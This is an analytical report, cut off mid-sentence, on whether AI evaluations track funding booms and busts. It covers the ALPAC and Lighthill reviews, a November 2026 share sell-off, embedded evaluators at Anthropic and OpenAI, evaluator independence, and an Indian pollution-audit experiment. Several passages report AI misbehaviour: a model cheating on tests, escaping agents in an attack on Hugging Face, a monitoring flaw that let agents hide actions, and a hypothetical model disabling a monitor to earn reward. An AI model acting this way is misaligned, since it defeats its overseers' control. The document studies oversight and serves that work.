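If evaluations of AI are too favorable to developers in a boom, they may become accurate or too harsh when investment falls. Official reviewers wrote well-known negative reports on AI research in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973, and years of scarce funding followed both. Another downturn may have begun in November 2026, when technology shares fell sharply.

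A harsh review may persuade a funder to cut funding, or a funder that already wants to save money may steer the reviewer towards a harsh conclusion. In either case the conclusion may be correct, and then the review has only corrected an earlier exaggeration. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the funder wanted before the review began and whether the reviewer's claims later proved correct.

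### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation for about a decade. That October the head of the foundation, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the three agencies paid for its work. According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in 10 years.

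The committee asked whether machine translation was needed and found more translators than the work required. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Nine information centres told the committee that a lack of translators had held them back, but seven of them were short of authorised posts rather than qualified translators.

The committee also considered how useful machine translations were to readers. The American Institutes for Research had tested readers on three English versions of Russian documents: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and that output corrected by a human editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two machine versions than with the human translation.

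| Subject | Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw output | 10% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Edited output | 3% lower | 11% lower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw output | 16% lower | 21% lower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Edited output | 5% lower | 11% lower | 23% lower |

Editing removed only part of machine translation's handicap, and the result was neither cheap nor fast. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, not counting overheads and equipment. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which was much cheaper even after allowing for the extra words English needs. The Air Force's system took 109 days to process an average document, while the translation service promised 50 pages in 15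 days.

ALPAC printed passages from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Sentences from a 1954 experiment by Georgetown University and IBM, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil", read much better because the researchers had used simple or selected text. ALPAC called such results "deceptively encouraging". Sponsors took about 10 years after the experiment to get an independent assessment.

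The committee concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of this. But it recommended continued support for research on computers and language as a science, whatever its practical use. It also saw promise in computer aids for human translators. In a German experiment, translators with a computer-made glossary made a third fewer errors than those without one, who took 66% longer on average.

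Some scientists feared that the agencies would cut more than the committee advised. The fear was reasonable, because most funded research on language processing at the time pursued full machine translation (Hutchins 1996). In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, described this fear in a letter that the academy printed at the front of the report. He included Pierce's estimate that research on computers and language deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

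By 1967, only a few US institutions had machine-translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Nelson (1967) wrote in the journal *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose." The translation company Pangeanic notes that American research did not stop suddenly and that projects such as the one at Wayne State University continued.

The 1966 report probably caused at least part of the decline. Funding had not fallen first, since several agencies were proposing to spend more on machine translation, which the committee found ironic. Still, a list of surviving projects does not show how much funding each had lost, and the sponsors may already have been losing patience when they asked for advice.

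### The Lighthill report

Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council (SRC), seems to have influenced its reviewer more directly. The SRC was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow and had no background in AI. He completed his survey in July 1972, and the SRC published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

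In *What is science for?*, the historian Agar (2020) went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given this apparently independent review "a preliminary steer". The Royal Society (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Lighthill had little to gain financially, since he charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

Agar also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so the council may not have needed to push him. A funder can get a harsh review by choosing a reviewer with suitable views, much as a bond issuer can choose a generous rating agency. But *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, a later discussion of the affair, defends the appointment as normal British practice and ranks Lighthill among the better choices of this kind.

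Lighthill read the literature and consulted researchers, but ran no tests. He judged that work on advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He was far more critical of what he called "building robots", which included most research on general problem-solving, such as programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

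Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has *n* choices at each of *r* steps has *nʳ* possible paths. With 30 choices per move, a chess program that looks six moves ahead has 729 million paths to consider. Programs succeeded only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the particular problem. Lighthill reported, and evidently shared, the view that before 2000 nobody would build a general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge.

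Lighthill was reacting to extraordinary promises. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He also described something close to the boom hypothesis. He wrote that where military and similar agencies paid for research, scientists commonly avoided disagreeing in public because they hoped this would increase total funding. He noted, too, that computer manufacturers had spent heavily on chess programs because a spectacular victory would help sell their machines.

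The replies were less hostile than the report's reputation might suggest. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aims, and that its merit didn't depend on fulfilling the wilder forecasts. But he thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. Donald Michie, founder of the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had listed leading American researchers among his sources without asking for their opinions.

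McCarthy, one of those Americans, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", because he had overlooked the study of problem-solving for its own sake. Yet McCarthy considered AI "only moderately successful" so far. He complained that many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what others could learn from it.

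According to a later introduction to the report, British AI then lost the confidence of the academic establishment, including the council, for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982. Lighthill claimed in a letter that year that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, though he was defending his own work. The lean years also had other possible causes. Britain went through a recession in the mid-1970s, and Sutherland's low opinion of the existing research suggests that some of it might have struggled for money even without the report.

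The Lighthill case offers some evidence that a funder's wish to limit spending can make an evaluation harsher. However, the council faced a growing demand for money and had not yet cut its support for AI. Nobody can know whether Lighthill would have reached a milder conclusion if the council had not steered him.

### Which verdicts held up

The last column of the table gives a judgement of each claim in the two reviews, based on what happened afterwards and on the years for which the claim was meant to hold.

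| Claim | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC: no useful machine translation is in prospect | It took decades to become useful for general text | Right about the near future |
| ALPAC: computers can help human translators | Such aids became standard tools | Right |
| ALPAC: translation is too small a business to justify heavy spending | Use grew enormously once translation was almost free | Right only at the prices of the time |
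| Lighthill: no general learning system with broad knowledge before 2000 | None appeared | Right |
| Lighthill: reading handwriting appears "completely out of reach" | Banks used computers to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s | Too harsh |
| Lighthill: programs succeed only with detailed human knowledge of one field | Modern language models learn from general text | Right for decades, then wrong |
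| Lighthill's correspondents: human-scale intelligence is possible in the 1980s | It did not appear | Far too optimistic |

The technical verdict on translation held up nine years later, when *Machine Translation* (Locke, 1975) repeated as still true a remark from 1966 that computers cannot predict meaning. ALPAC was less successful in judging demand. It knew that requests for free translations under one government scheme were five times what the scheme could supply, but it refused to call this a shortage, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. This was sensible when each translation took a person's time, but computers later made translation almost free, and people wanted far more of it.

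Both reviews were therefore largely accurate corrections of earlier exaggeration. Their worst effects probably came from funders who used a correct verdict about the next few years to decide whether to fund research that needed decades. The ALPAC report had warned against this by asking for long-term research on language, so it was less harsh than the reaction to it.

The next bust was mainly commercial. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, but the business then declined. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry. Customers' disappointment could explain such cutbacks even if evaluations of the programs had not become stricter.

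### The sell-off of November 2026

American share prices peaked in October 2026 and then fell in two steep stages. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and technology firms dominate the Nasdaq Composite.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The S&P 500 reaches its record |
| 5 November | The S&P 500 falls 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading after it raises $91 billion |
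| 20 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.28%, for a loss of about 10% over the week |
| 23 November | US stock futures rebound sharply |

*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq was 11.9% below its October record by 5 November. Daily Sabah reports that the fall on 20 November wiped out the index's remaining gains for the year. According to the news site Fakti, which summarises an analysis by the *Wall Street Journal*, the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its record, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 48% from its peak for the year.

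Reporters and analysts named several causes of the sell-off. In early November elections, voters in many places backed limits on new data centres, which threatened to make the centres slower and more expensive to build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month, though the board reinstated him on 23 November. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) adds that interest rates were high and that Anthropic's listing tested how much investors would pay for an AI company. Many investors also doubted that profits would ever justify the industry's spending and debts.

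None of these explanations involves a disappointing benchmark or a failed safety test. In early November, Martin wrote in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that AI technology clearly worked, but compared it with the internet, which also worked and still crashed the markets. Croucher suggests that the fall reflected doubts about how companies finance AI. Commentators could therefore doubt the shares while still believing that the systems worked. Two columns are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the market can fall for reasons other than a harsher evaluation of AI.

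### Share prices, revenue and funding

AI companies' share prices can fall even when the companies aren't taking in less money. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November even though it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Anthropic raised its $91 billion in the middle of the sell-off. Fakti reports that Anthropic's shares slipped to $88.91 soon after the listing and presents this as a fall from the offer price, but it gives the offer price as $83, so buyers at that price would still have had a gain.

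A downturn may not affect developers and evaluators equally. A developer's customers may keep buying while investors become more sceptical of benchmark scores or demand better ones. A foundation that pays independent evaluators may have less to give if its investments have fallen. Anthropic could therefore still have plenty of cash after a stock-market downturn that forced the organisations testing its models to cut staff.

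Share prices could still affect the other sources of money after a delay. Martin cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that more than half of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. If the investing firms become poorer, they may have less to invest. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found most of the large US cloud companies were spending more cash than they generated, so they increasingly relied on borrowing. Lenders could therefore slow the boom by lending less, even if customers kept buying AI.

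The date the downturn began depends on the measure used. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had already fallen 70% from their peak in May, five months before the wider market turned. A researcher who dated the downturn from CoreWeave's peak would count GPT-6 Astra as a downturn release, while one who used the S&P 500 would count it as a boom release. One who used Nvidia's revenue would find no downturn. Researchers should choose their measure before they look at the evaluations, or they could pick the date that gives the result they expect.

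### What the next year could reveal

A few weeks of falling prices are not enough to show whether the market affects evaluations. Before prices fell, developers had already trained and tested many of the models released in November. Careful reviews also take time. The ALPAC committee submitted its report 16 months after its first meeting, and Lighthill finished his about 10 months after Flowers first wrote to him. A downturn that ended by the new year might have no visible effect on evaluations.

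The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 and the investigations that followed also gave developers strong reasons to be more careful while the market was still rising. If system cards become franker in 2027, the improvement may be a delayed response to those events rather than to the sell-off. There will also be few comparable model releases in any single year.

Harsher evaluations could make developers look more dishonest. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 70%, the developer reports 73%, and an independent evaluator measures 70%, leaving a gap of 3 points. If the evaluator loses staff, tries less hard to bring out the model's best performance and measures only 65%, the gap grows to 8 points, although the developer has exaggerated no more than before. Weak testing also makes a model look safer, so cutting evaluators' budgets could lead them to underestimate both its abilities and its dangers.

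The table lists results on capability tests that would help to separate the explanations, provided that funding for developers has actually fallen by then.

| Observation by late 2027 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reporting gaps shrink at most developers, on tests of the same age and kind | Booms inflate published results |
| Gaps grow mainly at developers that are short of cash | Lack of money leads to exaggeration |
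| Gaps stay the same, and evaluators work as hard as before | The bias is constant |
| Gaps grow after evaluators lose staff or time | The independent scores have become too low |
| Reviewers judge an unchanged model more harshly on the same evidence | Verdicts overshoot in downturns |

The last observation would be the most direct test of excessive harshness. Reviewers could assess a model from September 2026 now and again in a year, using the same test records and written standard. The model's abilities would not have changed, so a harsher verdict would have to come from a change in the reviewers. Reviewers would find it difficult to ignore how much better newer models had become, so it would help to include some records from older models whose quality is well known.

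Telling whether funding cuts caused harsh verdicts or resulted from them requires dated records. Evaluators and their funders could publish the original request for each review, any guidance the funder gave and the date of each budget decision. Agar could identify how Lighthill was steered because letters survived in an archive, but his account appeared 47 years after the council published the report.

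## Embedded evaluators in 2026: outside assessors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Such an evaluator can look for signs of pressure while the people involved still work there, whereas Agar had to rely on old letters. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Anthropic then chose a consulting firm that it pays and already does business with. OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in November, on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

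### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer uses a model internally long before the public does, and the model could do damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the procedures around a model, including whether monitoring software covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research also cites the problem that models can recognise tests.

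The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the argument. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and on a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Apollo Research says that testing final versions could not have caught the problem. That may be slightly too strong, since METR had tested Sol in June, including a version without safeguards, and had caught it cheating. But METR was measuring how well the model did software tasks, and its test could hardly have predicted what many agents would do together inside OpenAI's own test environment.

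Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make before it continues:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

An evaluator with only the finished model can test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. Testing the other two requires training records and logs of internal use. Suppose a model in training sometimes passes a programming task by switching off a monitor, and the training software rewards it for passing. An evaluator with the records can count how often this happened, even if the finished model never does it in a test.

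An outsider can also read confidential records and publish only the conclusion. Apollo Research sees this as a way to make a developer's claims credible without revealing its secrets. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders could learn, but argues that detecting hidden subversion takes other skills, which one outside team could use at several companies. Apollo Research hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the argument.

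A pilot at OpenAI gives it some independent support. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. No test of a finished model would have revealed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

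### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's fees will come directly from Anthropic. Over the next five years, the two companies each expect to put $1 billion or more into AI safety.

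Accenture has a second commercial tie to Anthropic on top of the issuer-pays arrangement. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. Anthropic describes a joint product that helps large companies introduce Claude Code, its programming tool, across their engineering departments. If Accenture reported something alarming about Claude, it could lose sales of its own. A rating agency that helped sell the bonds it rated would be in a similar position.

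A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would on its only customer. It also has a reputation to lose, but credit rating agencies cited their own reputations as a safeguard before 2007. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

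### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine the largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and will also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models do what people intend. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training.

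Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail about the terms of an agreement. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's announcement of all four agreements lists what each organisation may examine. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these agreements with Accenture's and with the summer pilot.

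| Evaluator | Payer | Access | Duration | Choice of staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Promised to be like an employee's | Unclear | Unclear | Standards not settled |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR unpaid, Redwood unclear | Code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | One researcher from each | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
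| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI approves interviewees in advance | Two reports, which OpenAI may partly redact |
| METR at OpenAI | METR unpaid | Models and records from one large training run | Unclear | Unclear | Report expected, terms unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Approved models and safety documents | Unclear | OpenAI approves interviewees in advance | Report expected, terms unclear |
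| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

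### How far this is from an employee's access

Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, compared the November terms with an ordinary job. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

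The approved list matters because evaluators do not always know what to ask about. Suppose 10 of a developer's 1,000 employees know of a problem that no document records. If evaluators may speak to 20 employees chosen at random, they have an 18% chance of speaking to at least one of the 10. If they may speak to 200, the chance is 89%. A real list is not random. OpenAI will presumably include the people who worked on the models in question, which improves the odds, but it could also leave out known critics.

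METR's agreement gives it more freedom in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But in October METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its arrangement would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the "less expansive" wording comes from OpenAI's own footnote.

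OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Developers also have a legitimate worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is presumably why the two researchers in the summer pilot had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises. An evaluator who works for several developers poses more of a risk than an employee who works for one.

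That is a good reason for strict rules on devices and confidentiality, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator who can already read source code must not talk freely to the people who wrote it. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that the agreements, which no one forced OpenAI to make, are welcome but do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September that asks only for independent assessment. Accenture's access matches the pledge on paper, but no one can yet compare the promise with what Accenture has actually seen.

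### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators' access is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress their findings. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which of their confidential information METR could disclose. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

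Apollo Research obtained better terms in November. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. It will also list the questions it could not assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

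A stricter rule applies to anything evaluators learn in conversation. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was off for a week in October, Apollo Research can publish this only if it verifies it independently, perhaps from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but might not learn what. The rule also protects OpenAI from rumours, because an engineer can be wrong.

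### The dismissals in October

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was still negotiating with the evaluators. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages. He feared this would let OpenAI "cut corners on safety behind closed doors".

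An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company disputed Balesni's characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the employees shared and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

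Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably make the November rules more restrictive in practice. An employee who has a concern but is not on the approved list must expect OpenAI to find out about it. Employees who believe Balesni may decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk, even if OpenAI would never have objected.

### METR's money and people

METR takes part in more of these arrangements than any other evaluator. It accepts no payment for its assessments, a policy it restates in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its income is mainly donations from foundations (such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences), pooled charitable funds, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

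METR's donation rules also seem to have become stricter. In an undated appeal for donations, METR said it was open to gifts from employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Its current rules bar donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. If the appeal is older, as seems likely, METR gave up a source of money while AI employees were becoming rich.

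METR's free use of developers' models is worth a great deal because testing AI agents has become expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing each of several agents on a single cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars. Refusing cash therefore removes only some of the developer's leverage, since METR would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests if the developer withdrew its free credits.

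METR says that it has to compete directly with developers for researchers, and that developers' pay has risen so steeply that fundraising limits its recruiting. As with the rating agencies, a shortage of skilled staff could make assessments less accurate in a boom even if no evaluator wanted to please anyone.

People also move between evaluators and AI companies or have close ties to both. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently joined METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials defend such ties by saying that the field is small, but some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators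 too close to the companies.

These ties bear on how well METR can serve as a check on Anthropic. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not whether it follows its developers' intentions. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR also assessed Anthropic shortly before its stock-market listing, and one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. It isn't clear which way a biased evaluator would lean, because a finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would alarm people who fear losing control of AI but might please investors.

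### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

The AEF-1 standard, published by an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' independence as well as testing time. NPR notes that the group's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Under the standard, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose an ownership stake held by a competitor.

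Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers these conditions full of loopholes. People involved in the project had pointed him to AEF-1 after he criticised the forum's ties to the industry, but it did not change his mind. He says that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are specific to AI and that it omits a large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

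His simplest objection is that the words "at the same time" allow an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, to truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent employment.

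The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic also counted as a "no". But Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures section for this, so METR had evidently told readers about the talks. His example therefore shows a gap in the checklist more than an attempt to hide something. Readers would still need to know what METR did about the talks, for example whether the evaluator wrote any of the conclusions.

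The prospect of a job at a developer can give an evaluator a large financial reason to soften a report. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and hopes for a job at a developer that pays four times as much. If a harsh report lowers the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, it costs the evaluator an average of $60,000 for each year in the new job. In a downturn, the developer may stop hiring, and then the harsh report costs nothing. This is one of the clearest ways an evaluator's bias could follow the market, though there is no evidence that anyone has softened a report for this reason. A careful, critical report might instead impress an employer.

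Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. The hope of another offer from OpenAI would be a reason to be too kind, and the two pressures can't be expected to cancel out.

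He also criticises AEF-1 for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in a developer would lose money if an unfavourable report lowered the share price. But donors who fund research on AI's dangers may want evaluators to find some, so the direction of this bias is uncertain too. Disclosure would at least let readers take any bias into account. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not exclude all donors with such stakes, because a person can own shares in a company without working there.

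Evaluators' need for future access is the hardest problem to solve with a rule of this kind. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure Lawrence Chan described to go easy on a developer so as to be invited back. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but every voluntary evaluator hopes so, and the developer can still choose someone else. Laws that require audits, or a central body that pays for them, might do more.

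### If a downturn cut the funding

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding for this work unpredictable and insufficient. METR's variety of donors gives it some protection, but a single fall in share prices could make many of them poorer. Transluce, also a non-profit, may face the same risk.

Testing need not fall as much as donations do. Suppose an evaluator receives $12 million a year and each researcher costs $400,000, so it employs 30. If its income halves and pay stays the same, it can keep 15. If developers also stop hiring and the cost of a researcher falls to $300,000, it can keep 20. It might also recruit people whom developers had dismissed. They would bring useful knowledge, but they would also add to the number of staff who had recently worked for developers, which worries Bak-Coleman.

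Developers might become more or less generous with free credits. One with idle computers could give credits away at little cost to itself, while one short of cash might start to charge for them. If developers charged, METR would have to choose between testing less and accepting more help from the companies it assesses.

Accenture's position depends on Anthropic's finances rather than on donors. Anthropic raised $91 billion in November, so it can afford the work for now, and each company expects to invest $1 billion over five years. If Accenture's own business declined, the partnership would become more valuable to it, and it would have more reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

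Apollo Research and Goodfire could sell more if funding ran short. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social aim, and it promotes a monitoring product. Such a company can earn money when donations fall, but some of its best potential customers are the developers it assesses. Goodfire has relied on investors, and if they stopped investing, it would have more reason to accept a developer's contract or an offer to buy it.

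OpenAI could also let any of its agreements lapse. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer that needed to save money could reduce all three without announcing an end to the programme. It could offer evaluators fewer staff to interview or less computing power, or release models before the reports were ready.

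OpenAI was already negotiating in October, and its worries about secrecy had nothing to do with share prices. The difference between September's pledge and November's terms therefore doesn't show an early effect of the downturn, even though American share prices peaked between the two dates. The end of Apollo Research's pilot will be more informative, because OpenAI will then have to decide whether to renew it, how much access to give and who will pay. If the pilot's four months began with the announcement, it ends in mid-March 2027.

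## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the AI audit laws of 2026

Anthropic chose and pays its embedded evaluator, and OpenAI can let its agreements with evaluators lapse. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when an audited company loses this kind of control. Auditors there had routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Researchers then chose the auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Most of the false reports disappeared, and the plants polluted less. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of large AI developers, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

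### Pollution reports for sale

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire an outside firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

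Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, because the team had to visit in three seasons, take samples and pay a laboratory. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

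Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% fell within that range. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than documenting a very low one, so plants that had cut their emissions got little credit.

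### Four changes to the rules

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor assigned by lottery. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund raised by the researchers. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

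To measure accuracy, they compared the two readings for each pollutant *p*:

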